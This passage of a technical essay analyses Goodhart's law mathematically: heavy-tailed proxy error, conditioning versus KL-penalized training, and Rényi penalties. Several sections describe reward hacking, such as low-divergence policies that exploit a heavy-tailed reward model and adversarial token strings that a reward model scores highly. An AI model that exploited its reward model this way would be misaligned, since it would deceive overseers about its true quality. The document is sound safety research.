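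### Condensation without heavy-tailed terms

All of these results assume independent terms. Defaveri and Smith (2026), in *Dynamical phase transition for a logarithm observable in chaotic systems*, find the same transition in a deterministic sequence whose terms have exponential tails. Their main example is the doubling map, which starts from a random number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubles it and discards the whole-number part. They sum −ln x over the first n numbers x in the sequence. Each −ln x has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so if the terms were independent, Cramér's theorem would apply to the sum with a positive rate.

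But a very small number is followed by other small numbers, because it takes many doublings to return to an ordinary size. If the sequence reaches 10^−9, the next 30 or so numbers are also small. Their contributions fall steadily from about 20.7 to near zero and add up to roughly 310. In general, a run that starts at ε lasts about ln(1/ε)/ln 2 steps and contributes about (ln ε)²/(2 · ln 2). The probability of reaching a number below ε is proportional to ε, so the probability that one run contributes at least A falls like exp(−c√A), with c = √(2 · ln 2). The dependence between terms alone produces this stretched exponential, which has α = 1/2.

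A run is short compared with the whole sequence, so Defaveri and Smith treat it as almost independent of the rest. The exponent in the probability then has the same form as F(y, z), with different constants, and at the transition a single run supplies two thirds of the excess. For a sequence of 1,000 numbers, the leading-order critical excess is about 400, and about 270 of it comes from a run of roughly 28 consecutive terms. The largest term in that run is only about 19, so a search for one enormous term would miss the run.

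The same transition appears in two other chaotic maps. The derivation is not mathematically rigorous. Simulations with 200 to 1,600 terms approach the predicted rate function very slowly, but a corrected theory modelled on Smith's agrees closely with the simulations at 1,600 terms.

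## Two summands with different tails: which one absorbs the excess

A proxy reward U = V + X has only two terms, the true value V and the error X, and their distributions may differ. When U is very high, the tails of V and X determine how much of the excess is true value. It helps to start with two terms that have the same distribution, because the property that matters in that case also matters when the distributions differ.

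### Two identical terms and a growing total

Lehtomaa (2018), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, fixes the sum of two independent, non-negative terms with the same density p at d, and studies the first term's share of the total as d grows. The density of this share at s is proportional to p(ds) · p(d(1 − s)).

The split depends on the curvature of log p at large values. A density is *log-concave* where log p is concave and *log-convex* where log p is convex. The share tends to one half if p is eventually log-concave, meaning log-concave beyond some point, and to 0 or 1 with equal probability if p is eventually log-convex. For exponential terms log p is a straight line, so every split was equally likely in the earlier examples.

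The curvature also has to be strong enough. Lehtomaa requires that the difference between the slopes of log p at ds and d(1 − s), multiplied by d, grow without limit. Lognormal densities satisfy this condition, and so do densities proportional to exp(−x^α) for any α other than 1. Power laws don't, but he shows directly that one term still makes up nearly all of the sum. The density x² · exp(−x) also fails the condition. It is log-concave, but the share has a density proportional to s²(1 − s)² whatever the total is, so it lies between a quarter and three quarters about 79% of the time.

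Curvature and tail weight are different properties. Lehtomaa's example is a density proportional to exp(−x − √x), which is light-tailed because it falls faster than exp(−x). It is also log-convex, so one term supplies nearly all of a large total. As with tilting, the factor exp(−x) cancels once the sum is fixed, so the terms split the total exactly as two stretched exponentials with density proportional to exp(−√x) would. A density proportional to exp(−x + √x) has a heavier tail but is log-concave, so two terms with this density split a large total evenly.

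This light-tailed example also shows that the definition of a single big jump matters, and Lehtomaa notes that there is no consensus on one. The density exp(−x − √x) does not satisfy the catastrophe principle, because the probability that the larger term exceeds x, given that the sum does, tends to about 0.23 instead of 1. The sum typically exceeds x by only about 1, while the smaller term averages about 6. The larger term therefore usually falls a little short of x, even though its share of the total tends to 1.

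Log-convex densities have decreasing hazard rates and log-concave densities have increasing ones. (Lehtomaa's paper states the reverse, although the inequality it uses gives the correct direction.) When the two terms have different distributions, the hazard rate is more useful.

### How the error's tail reweights the true value

Suppose V and X are independent, and we know only that U exceeds a high threshold t. (Earlier sections used t for the tilt, but here it is always the threshold.) An output with true value v passes if its error exceeds t − v, so the density of V among the outputs that pass is proportional to its original density multiplied by P(X > t − v).

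Dividing by P(X > t), which doesn't depend on v, turns this factor into

P(X > t − v) / P(X > t) = exp(the integral of X's hazard rate from t − v to t).

If the hazard rate is close to a constant h over that range, the factor is approximately exp(hv), so selecting for high U tilts the distribution of V by h. An output with one more unit of true value needs one less unit of error to pass, which makes it about exp(h) times as likely to pass.

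The factor never decreases as v increases, so under independence the average V of the selected outputs is at least the average V of all outputs, however heavy the tail of X is. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an online appendix with early versions of the proofs discussed below, includes this result as an exercise.

If V is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², tilting by h shifts its mean to σ²h. When the hazard rate changes noticeably between t − v and t, the relevant hazard rate is the one at t − v, where v is the likeliest value of the error V. This v solves v = σ² · h(t − v).

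There is also an exact version for Gaussian V. Cunningham (2026), in *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, uses a result known as Tweedie's formula, which in this notation is

E[V | U = u] = −σ² · (the derivative of log p(u)), where p is now the density of U.

The formula follows from writing p(u) as the average of V's Gaussian density at u − X. Differentiating that density with respect to u multiplies it by −(u − X)/σ², which is −V/σ². Averaging the formula over all u above t shows that the expected V, given U > t, is σ² times the hazard rate of U at t.

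Cunningham points out that the expected value of V given U falls as U increases wherever the density of U is log-convex. To check this, we need to know that V is Gaussian and independent of X, but not how X is distributed.

### Four kinds of error

The table shows the expected V among outputs that pass the threshold when V is a standard Gaussian.

| Error X | Hazard rate of X at x | Expected V, U > 10 | Expected V, U > 100 | Expected V, U > 10,000 |
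|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | about x | 5.1 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Density proportional to exp(−x^1.5), x ≥ 0 | about 1.5√x | 3.8 | 13.9 | 149 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power law, tail x^(−3) | 3/x | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |

If the error X is Gaussian with variance τ², its hazard rate at a large x is about x/τ². Solving v = σ²(t − v)/τ² gives v = t · σ²/(σ² + τ²), so V's share of the excess equals its share of the variance. Eric Neyman's essay *How much do you believe your results* considers a trial that measures an intervention's quality plus noise, where quality and noise have equal variance. A measured performance of 4 then implies an expected quality of 2.

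The correlation between U and V among the selected outputs nevertheless goes to zero as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With both variances equal to 1 and a threshold of 20, the correlation falls from 0.71 before selection to about 0.07, but the expected V is slightly over 10. The correlation is low because the selected outputs have almost the same U. A low correlation among the best-scoring outputs therefore doesn't show that further selection has stopped improving V.

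An error with density proportional to exp(−x^1.5) has a tail lighter than an exponential but heavier than a Gaussian. At t = 100, the equation v = 1.5 · √(100 − v) gives v of about 13.9, and the error supplies the other 86.1. For larger thresholds, V grows like 1.5√t, so it increases without limit while its share of the total tends to zero. Selection therefore still increases the amount of true value, but it becomes very inefficient.

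**Exponential error.** The hazard rate is a constant λ, and the expected V levels off at λσ². El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result when V is uniform between 0 and 1. Once the threshold is above 1, every selected output needs positive error to pass, the reweighting is exactly exp(λv), and the expected V no longer depends on the threshold. With λ = 10 (an error standard deviation of 0.1), the expected V rises from 0.5 to about 0.90 and stays there. Raising the threshold further doesn't lower the expected V, but all of the additional score is error.

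Whether V stops increasing as the total grows also depends on V's own tail. If V is exponential with rate 2 and X is exponential with rate 1, tilting doubles V's mean from 0.5 to 1. If V has the smaller rate, the tilted law doesn't exist, and V supplies nearly all of a large total.

**Power-law error.** If the tail of X is x^(−α), its hazard rate is α/x, and V's gain is about ασ²/t. This approaches zero as the threshold rises, but the gain can be substantial at lower thresholds. For the power law in the table, with a minimum error of 1, the expected V is 0.99 at a threshold of 2, 1.28 at 3, 1.11 at 4 and 0.77 at 5. About 9.5% of outputs exceed 3, and about 0.1% exceed 10. Keeping the top tenth of outputs therefore improves V about four times as much as keeping the top thousandth.

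Cunningham gives everyday examples of the same rise and fall. If an online experiment on a website change shows a 2% improvement, with an error of 1%, that is persuasive evidence that the change worked. If it shows a 50% improvement, the most likely explanation is that someone set up the experiment incorrectly.

Statisticians often want an estimate to behave this way. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) describes an example in which one observation moves steadily further from the rest of the data. The observation pulls the fitted line after it if the model assumes Gaussian errors, but not if the model assumes errors with a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution, because the extreme observation is then explained by a large error. By the same reasoning, someone choosing outputs by their score learns least about V from the highest scores.

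### Two theorems for general distributions

Kwa and colleagues prove general theorems for the two extremes, in which V either returns to its original average or grows without limit. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. It requires X to be subexponential and t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) to tend to 0 for some p > 1, which means the tail of V must be lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Then E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows, so in the limit, selecting for high U does not raise the expected value of V. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

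The proof divides the possible values of V using a cut-off k, which grows with t but so slowly that P(X > t − k) and P(X > t) are nearly equal:

1. V is below −k. Such values are rare to begin with, and selection makes them rarer.
2. V is between −k and k. The tail of X is so flat near t that the reweighting factor is close to 1 throughout this range, so the distribution of V hardly changes.
3. V is between k and t − k. Both V and X then have to be fairly large, which is much less likely than X being very large alone. The proof for two power-law terms used the same fact.
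4. V is above t − k. Here V supplies nearly the whole total, and the condition on its tail makes this too rare to affect the average.

The condition needs the factor of t because V is itself about as large as t in the last case. Suppose X has tail x^(−3) and V has tail x^(−3.5). At a threshold of 10,000, a large V produces about 1% of the selected outputs, and V has an ordinary value in the other 99%. But that 1% adds about 140 to the average V, and the addition grows like √t, so the expected V goes to infinity even though the typical V doesn't improve. If the tail of V is x^(−4.5) instead, the addition tends to zero and the theorem applies.

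El-Mhamdi and Hoang also study the case where V and X both follow power laws. They claim that U and V are negatively correlated among strongly selected outputs whenever the error has the heavier tail. But their formula gives a negative correlation only if the two exponents differ by more than 1, which is the same boundary as in Theorem 5. When the difference is smaller, the constant changes sign and the correlation is positive.

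They also find that the damage may appear only under very strong selection. In a numerical example where the tails of X and V are x^(−2.5) and x^(−6), selection becomes counterproductive only when it keeps about one output in four million. For a V that is uniform between 0 and 1, with a very small power-law error, this happens under much weaker selection, when the fraction kept is roughly the ratio of the error's standard deviation to V's. The same error distribution can therefore be harmless or harmful at a given level of selection, depending on how far V's distribution extends.

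Theorem 6 covers error X whose tail is light enough that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0. This means that when t is large, an error that exceeds t is very unlikely to exceed t + 1. Gaussian error satisfies this condition, as does error with density proportional to exp(−x^1.5). If V also has no upper bound, E[V | U > t] goes to infinity, whether the tail of V is light or heavy.

For any level c, the proof compares outputs with V below c to outputs with V above c + 1. To pass, an output in the lower group needs at least one more unit of error than an output in the higher group. Selection therefore multiplies the ratio of the lower group's probability to the higher group's by at most P(X > t − c)/P(X > t − c − 1), which tends to 0 as t grows. So for every c, the share of selected outputs with V below c also tends to 0.

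Theorem 6 requires more than light tails. Exponential error is light-tailed, but the ratio of successive tail probabilities is a constant exp(−λ), and the expected V can level off. For some error distributions, the expected V has no limit. If the error X can take only the values 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, a threshold just above 100 is easiest to pass with an error of 100 and a slightly high V. At a threshold of 150, a Gaussian V almost never makes up the difference, so the error almost always has to be at least 1,000, and V is ordinary again. The expected V keeps rising and falling as the threshold t increases.

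Kwa and colleagues checked the pattern in a simulation. They drew V with a standard deviation of 2 and, in most cases, X with a standard deviation of 1. They kept the output with the highest U out of N, for N up to 65,536, and repeated this 100 times. With Gaussian error, V rose steadily with N. With lognormal or Student's t errors, V started to decline at an N of about 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations, and at a much larger N in the sixth. When the error followed a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, V never rose significantly above zero. The decline toward the limit in Theorem 5 can therefore begin at modest levels of selection, even though the error was the smaller source of variation in most of these cases.

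Some readers of the early online version objected to the word "catastrophic". In Theorem 5 the selected outputs are as good on average as unselected ones, and one commenter worried that an AI company might take this as proof that the worst case is harmless. The authors replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model completely loses an earlier skill when it learns a new one. They also argued that returning to the starting point could be very bad, because training has failed if a language model ends up no better aligned than its base model, and because an arbitrary action by a much more capable system could do irreversible damage.

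That second argument depends on how good or bad the average unselected output is, which the theorem doesn't specify. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a similar distinction about *hackable* rewards, those for which the proxy scores one policy above another that is strictly better by the true reward. Even if we know that a reward is hackable, we don't know whether training will produce a beneficial or detrimental policy, let alone a catastrophic one.

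### When the error depends on the true value

Several commenters raised a more serious objection: V and X are unlikely to be independent. A proxy usually works well in the situations its designers had in mind and fails in others. For example, smiling faces are ordinarily a sign of happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike statues. A human expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but misjudge one written to manipulate the reader. One commenter thought catastrophic failure was much more likely to come from such dependence than from independent, heavy-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues agree that real reward models seem to violate the independence assumption.

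If the error X and the true value V are dependent, the reweighting factor for an output with true value v becomes P(X > t − v | V = v). This factor no longer has to increase with v, because the distribution of the error can change with v.

A counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows that independence cannot be replaced with the weaker assumption that the error X is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. Let V be a standard Gaussian. When V is between −1 and 1, X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise X is exactly zero. An output can then pass a high threshold t either through a V above t with no error, or through an ordinary V and a large error. At t = 10, the large error is more than 10^16 times as likely. The expected V of the outputs that pass therefore stays bounded as t increases, whereas with the same Gaussian error at every V it would grow like t/5. Removing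 the error for the best and worst outputs thus removes nearly all the benefit of strong selection.

Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected V in this example as 0, but the reweighting rule gives 1. For outputs with V between −1 and 1, the factor is still approximately exp(hv), where h, the hazard rate of a Gaussian error with variance 4, is about t/4. As the threshold t rises, h grows and V concentrates near 1. The expected V is about 0.77 at a threshold of 20 and 0.96 at 100. Their conclusion is unaffected because both limits are finite.

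Dependence does less damage when V and X are jointly Gaussian. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider a true value with variance a, an error with variance b and a covariance of c between them. The expected V grows like

t · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They assume that a is greater than b, which makes this positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, V falls by a quarter of a unit for each unit of U. But a + c is the covariance between V and U, so V falls as U rises only if the proxy was negatively correlated with V from the start. In a jointly Gaussian model, a proxy that is positively correlated with V overall never becomes harmful under strong selection.

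The second example shows how much damage dependence can do when the error is heavy-tailed. V is exponential with mean 1, and large errors are much more common when V is close to zero. Across all outputs, the tail of X is a power law. If the tail is x^(−2), the expected V at a threshold of 100 is about 0.0001, and if it is x^(−3), about 0.000001. So selection drives V towards its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. This is because a lighter tail makes very large errors rarer, and in this model a rarer error requires a smaller V. The relation between tail weight and harm that holds when errors are independent of V can therefore reverse when they depend on it.

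*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs an example in which V has no minimum and the error is equally likely to add or subtract a given amount, which grows rapidly as V becomes more negative. The error averages zero at every value of V, but the highest scores come mostly from terrible outputs with a large positive error.

The errors in that construction can be enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that V can still go to minus infinity when the error has mean zero and the same variance at every V. In their example, −V is exponential with mean 1, and the error's power-law tail is slightly heavier for worse outputs. Its exponent is 3 + 1/(1 − v), which falls from 4 at v = 0 towards 3 as v becomes very negative. They describe V's decline as infinitely harmful, but it is extremely slow. Weighing the rarity of a bad output against its heavier tail puts the likeliest V at roughly 1 − √(log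 t), where t is the threshold. That is about −2.7 at a threshold of a million, and only about −9 at a threshold of 10^43.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommender system shows a much larger loss at an ordinary level of selection. An algorithm repeatedly recommends content to a user, whose preferences drift towards what it has already shown. The measure used to choose among algorithms underestimates this drift. They drew 100,000 candidate algorithms. Although the correlation between the measure and the true goal was 0.8 across all candidates, the algorithm with the highest measure scored 986 on the true goal, less than 2% of the best available score of 56,539. The gap between measure and goal appeared heavy-tailed, but both the gap and the goal were fixed functions of the algorithm's single adjustable parameter, so the theorems for independent errors don't apply.

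## Conditioning on a high reward and training with a KL penalty

The theorems about two summands describe *conditioning*, which keeps the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and discards the rest. Developers more often train a model with a KL penalty, or sample several answers and keep the best one. The resulting distributions can be very different, especially when the reward is heavy-tailed.

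### Three ways to select for reward

A *policy* is a distribution over outputs for a given prompt. Let π₀ be the policy of the base model and U the proxy reward of an output.

Conditioning on U > t multiplies the probability of each output with U > t by 1/P(U > t). This factor is the same for all of these outputs, so the KL divergence from the base model is its logarithm, −log P(U > t). Keeping the best thousandth of outputs therefore gives a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

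*Best-of-n sampling* draws n outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. Let u be the fraction of the base model's outputs that a given output beats. If rewards vary continuously, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw and has density n · u^(n−1) for the best of n. The KL divergence is the average of log(n · u^(n−1)) under this density. Since log u averages −1/n, the result is

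log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound when a model has finitely many outputs. If a model has two equally likely outputs, for example, always returning the better one gives a divergence of log 2, about 0.69 nats. Best-of-n sampling can't exceed this, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

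The third method is training with a KL penalty of β per nat. Some developers limit the KL divergence instead, which is equivalent to choosing the β whose optimum has a divergence equal to the limit, if such an optimum exists.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let Z be the average of exp(U/β) over the base model's outputs, and suppose that Z is finite. Define π* as the base policy multiplied by exp(U/β) and divided by Z. For any policy π:

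1. The logarithm of π/π* equals log(π/π₀) − U/β + log Z.
2. Averaging over outputs drawn from π gives D(π‖π*) = D(π‖π₀) − E[U]/β + log Z, where D is the KL divergence and E[U] is the expected reward under π.
3. Rearranging gives E[U] − β · D(π‖π₀) = β · log Z − β · D(π‖π*).

The left-hand side of the last equation is the training objective. On the right, β · log Z is the same for every policy, so the objective is largest when D(π‖π*) is zero, which happens when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore the base policy tilted by 1/β, and a weaker penalty gives a stronger tilt. If rewards are Gaussian with variance σ², the optimum raises the expected reward by σ²/β and has a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats from the base policy.

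### When conditioning and tilting agree

Suppose a single reward has a standard Gaussian distribution, and each method is limited to a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. Conditioning raises the expected reward to 3.37, and best-of-n, with n about 2,700, raises it to 3.52. Tilting raises it to 3.72, the highest possible value for this divergence. The relative gap between conditioning and tilting narrows as the divergence grows. At 100 nats, their expected rewards are 13.96 and 14.14.

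Conditioning on a high reward and training with a KL penalty agree more fully when the reward is a sum over many tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model generates one at a time. If the tokens are independent, exp(U/β) is a product with one factor per token, so tilting the whole output tilts each token by 1/β. When the terms are light-tailed, conditioning on a high total leads to the same tilted law for each token, by the Gibbs conditioning principle.

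*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for best-of-n sampling. It assumes independent tokens and a bounded reward for each token, and sets n = exp(δm) for outputs of m tokens. As m grows, the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the tilted policy with a divergence of δm becomes negligible relative to m. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to outputs in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones.

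The required n soon becomes impractical as the number of tokens grows. At 0.1 nats per token, it is about 22,000 for 100 tokens and 5 × 10^21 for 500. For a single draw, Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that best-of-n and the tilt agree exactly for only one family of continuous reward distributions, in which the reward has a maximum and its distance below that maximum is exponentially distributed.

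Conditioning and tilting can also agree about the true value V when U = V + X has only two terms. If V and the error X are independent, exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so the KL-penalized optimum tilts V by 1/β whatever the distribution of X. Conditioning tilts V by roughly the hazard rate of X. For a standard Gaussian V and an error with density proportional to exp(−x^1.5), conditioning on U > 100 gave an average V of 13.9. Training with β = 0.072 has the same effect on V and gives an average error of about 86.

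### Heavy-tailed rewards at almost no cost

Conditioning on U > t works with heavy-tailed rewards because P(U > t) is positive for every t, but tilting fails because the normalizing constant Z is infinite for every β. The KL-penalized objective then has no optimum, because policies can make it arbitrarily large.

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues describes such policies. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with a mean as high as we like and a KL divergence from the original as small as we like. The construction raises the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and leaves the relative probabilities of outcomes within each side of t unchanged. As t grows, the mean rises by at least c in the limit, while the KL divergence goes to zero.

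Suppose a reward has tail x^(−3) and minimum value 1, so its mean is 1.5. It exceeds 10,000 with probability q = 10^−12. Raising this probability to p = 0.001 has two effects:

1. Values above 10,000 average 15,000, so the mean rises by about 0.001 · 15,000, or 15.
2. The density ratio takes only two values, so the KL divergence is p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The first term is 0.001 · log(10^9), about 0.0207, and the second is about −0.0010. The total is about 0.02 nats.

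The KL divergence is so small because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the new policy's outputs. The extreme outputs become a billion times more likely, but this contributes only log(10^9), about 20.7, in one output out of a thousand. A higher threshold makes the same increase in the mean even cheaper:

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Rise in the mean | KL divergence (nats) |
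|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 14.9 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 15.0 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

Conditioning on a reward above 11 gives the same mean reward of 16.5, with a KL divergence of 7.2 nats from the original policy. Best-of-n sampling needs about 1,800 samples to reach that mean, with a KL divergence of 6.5 nats. Both methods replace almost every ordinary output, while the policy in the example leaves 99.9% of outputs unchanged.

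Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues extends this construction to language models. The reward depends only on the finished text, and a model that chooses one token at a time can reproduce any distribution over finished texts. A language model's policy can therefore have an arbitrarily high expected reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model's policy in KL divergence.

### Light tails and the effect on true value

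Kwa and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that if the original distribution is light-tailed, the mean stays bounded when the KL divergence is bounded, and returns to its original value as the divergence goes to zero. A distribution with mean x has a divergence from the original of at least I(x), the rate function from Cramér's theorem. For a Gaussian, a divergence of 0.02 nats can therefore raise the mean by at most 0.2 standard deviations. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, raising the mean by 15 requires at least 12.2 nats. For heavy tails, I(x) is zero above the mean, which is why the divergence in Theorem 1 can be arbitrarily small.

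Kwa and colleagues combine these results for a light-tailed true value V and a heavy-tailed proxy reward U. The expected V then stays close to its starting value under the low-divergence policies from Theorem 3, however high the expected U is.

With a fixed limit on KL divergence instead, V could improve by a bounded amount, but Kwa and colleagues think it probably would not improve at all. They imagine a policy that can vary in the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. More extreme exploits raise the expected reward far more than better answers do, so optimization would tend to use the allowed divergence for exploits rather than quality.

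Theorem 4 covers the favourable case, in which X and V are both light-tailed and V has no upper bound. It states that the expected V under the KL-penalized optimum then goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The theorem also requires X and V to be independent, as Kwa and colleagues say in their discussion. If they are independent and their MGFs are finite for every t > 0, the result follows directly, because V is tilted by 1/β and its tilted mean grows without limit as 1/β increases.

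Light tails alone are not quite enough, because the MGF of an exponential error is infinite beyond a certain point. Let V be a standard Gaussian and X an exponential error with mean 1. When β is above 1, the optimum exists and the expected V is 1/β, which is always below 1. When β is 1 or less, the normalizer is infinite and a policy can raise the objective without limit by increasing X alone. Under conditioning, the expected V also levelled off at 1 with this error.

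### Replacing the KL penalty

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose penalizing *Rényi divergence* instead. For an order r above 1, it is 1/(r − 1) times the logarithm of the average of the density ratio raised to the power r − 1, where the average is over the new policy's outputs. It approaches the KL divergence as r approaches 1. Because it averages a power of the ratio instead of its logarithm, it is much more sensitive to rare outputs whose probability has increased enormously. The policy in the earlier example with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has an order-2 Rényi divergence of about 13.8 nats.

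With a limit on this divergence, the optimal policy usually gives zero weight to outputs below some reward threshold. Above the threshold, the weight grows as a power of the reward, linearly for order 2. The normalizer can therefore be finite even when the exponential tilt's normalizer is not. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi limit keeps the expected reward finite for stretched exponentials and lighter tails. Their bound doesn't cover the power law x^(−3), but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality does for order 2, because the variance is finite. At 0.02 nats of Rényi divergence, the mean of that reward can rise by at most 0.12.

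They also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several outputs for the same prompt. They made the proxy reward's tail artificially heavy by raising the reward to powers as high as 10 while keeping its sign. Under the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as training moved the policy away from its starting point. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the score typically rose and levelled off. The pattern was similar when they trained a model to attack a reward model with strings of tokens that need not make sense.

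Both experiments used a second reward model to stand in for true quality, and both used the same β for every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order increases, so the higher orders penalized any given policy at least as strongly as the lower ones, which may explain part of the improvement.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward also prevents the problem, but bounding the reward can distort the goal when true value is itself heavy-tailed, as with trading profits. The bound should apply to each output's reward, not just to the average. If training maximizes a bounded function of the average reward, minus a KL penalty, a policy with a few extreme outputs can get close to the maximum with almost no divergence, leaving V almost unchanged.

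### Finite outputs and incomplete training

Real language models have finitely many possible outputs, so Z is finite and the tilted optimum always exists, but it may not be useful. Suppose V is a standard Gaussian and X is an independent error with tail x^(−3), capped at 10,000. As β falls from 400 to 300, the share of the optimal policy's outputs with an error at or near the cap rises from about 8% to 99.7%. Yet the optimal policy raises the average V by only 1/β, or about 0.003. Raising it by 1 would require β = 1, at which nearly every output has the maximum error.

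Extreme outputs may also be so improbable that their reward doesn't justify the KL divergence needed to produce them. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, scores highly. The best sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2-chat. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.35 nats, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Conditioning on a high reward would raise the average reward far more for the same divergence.

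Training may never discover the policies in Theorem 1, because reinforcement learning usually improves a model using outputs it has sampled. If the base model produces an exploit with probability 10^−12, ten million samples have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. A weaker version of the exploit that the model produces more often could still lead training towards it in small steps. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the training dynamics. When the KL penalty is weak, they expect reward and KL divergence to grow together more often than the divergence goes to zero. V might then improve.

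### How closely trained models follow the tilt

The derivation of the optimum also shows that a trained policy's divergence from it, D(π‖π*), equals the shortfall in the training objective divided by β. With β = 0.1, a policy whose objective is 0.05 below the maximum has a divergence of half a nat from the tilted policy. Yang and colleagues prove a similar bound for training with a KL limit. A policy that earns nearly the best possible reward within the limit must therefore be close to the tilted policy, but a small shortfall can still allow a large divergence when β is small.

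Trained policies often fall noticeably short of the tilted policy, which has the highest possible reward at any given KL divergence. Yang and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n sampling achieved a higher reward than reinforcement learning at the same divergence, so the trained policies in those experiments were not optimal. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), a variant of best-of-n with a random, Poisson-distributed number of samples nearly matches the tilted optimum.

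*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO and PPO, another common reinforcement learning algorithm, concentrate on the dominant way of earning reward and neglect other good answers. *GFlowRL* (2026) repeats the claim. Zhu and colleagues train models to match what is essentially the tilted base policy, and report more diverse solutions to mathematics problems than with either algorithm. This is indirect evidence that ordinary training misses part of the tilted distribution, and it comes from researchers who are promoting an alternative.

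However, minimizing D(π‖π*) is the same problem as maximizing reward with a KL penalty, so the difference can't come from the ideal objective alone. It may come from the penalty's strength or from how each algorithm approximates the objective. Zhu and colleagues also divide log-probabilities by the answer's length, which changes the target.

The tilted base policy may not be the target of training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that some versions of GRPO measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of a fixed base model. If each round of training reached its own optimum, k rounds would tilt the base policy by k/β. Ten rounds with β = 1 would then have the same effect as a single optimization with β = 0.1, even though each round moved the policy only a little.

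*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) describes a more direct test that estimates the normalizer Z and then the divergence between the trained and tilted policies in both directions. Training with a KL penalty minimizes D(π‖π*), which can stay small even if the trained policy omits some of the outputs that the tilted policy produces. The reverse divergence, D(π*‖π), is more sensitive to such omissions, but estimating it requires samples from the tilted policy, which are usually hard to obtain. Few such measurements appear to exist for recent large models.

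## Adding up many reward components

Developers often build a language model's reward by adding several scores. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained models to write Python programs, using a weighted sum of seven components as the reward. The weights were 0.60 for passing every test, 0.30 for structural similarity to a reference program, 0.25 for running without errors, 0.20 for speed, and 0.05 each for correct format, valid syntax and successful compilation. Other rewards combine helpfulness with harmlessness, or add up a judge model's separate marks for each criterion in a checklist, called a *rubric*. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) treats weighted sums as the usual way to combine such objectives and notes that it is hard to keep one component from dominating the training signal.

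### The same tilt for every component

Let C1, …, Cm be the components after weighting, so that U = C1 + … + Cm. Training with a KL penalty of β per nat tilts the base policy by t = 1/β (t is the tilt again here, not a threshold). The tilting factor exp(tU) is the product of exp(tC1), …, exp(tCm). If the components are independent under the base policy, three things follow:

1. The joint density of the components is a product, and it remains a product after tilting. The components therefore stay independent, and each has its own distribution tilted by the same t.
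2. The normalizing constant is the product of the components' MGFs, so Λ(t) for the total is Λ1(t) + … + Λm(t).
3. The mean of component i rises from Λi'(0) to Λi'(t), a gain of Λi'(t) − Λi'(0).

For small t, this gain is approximately t times the variance of Ci. Doubling a component's weight quadruples its variance, and so quadruples how much it adds to the total at small t, although the gain only doubles when measured in the component's own units.

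One heavy-tailed component with a positive weight is enough to rule out a tilted optimum, however many light-tailed components there are.

### Unequal variances and unequal tails

Suppose a reward has 19 Gaussian components with variance 1 and one with variance 25. A tilt of strength t raises the mean of each component by exactly t times its variance, so the component with variance 25 accounts for 25/44 of the total gain, or about 57%, however strong the tilt is.

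Suppose the large component is instead exponential with rate 1. Its variance is 1, like the others, but its mean rises from 1 to 1/(1 − t), a gain of t/(1 − t). The 19 Gaussian components together gain 19t, so the exponential component's share of the total gain is 1/(20 − 19t).

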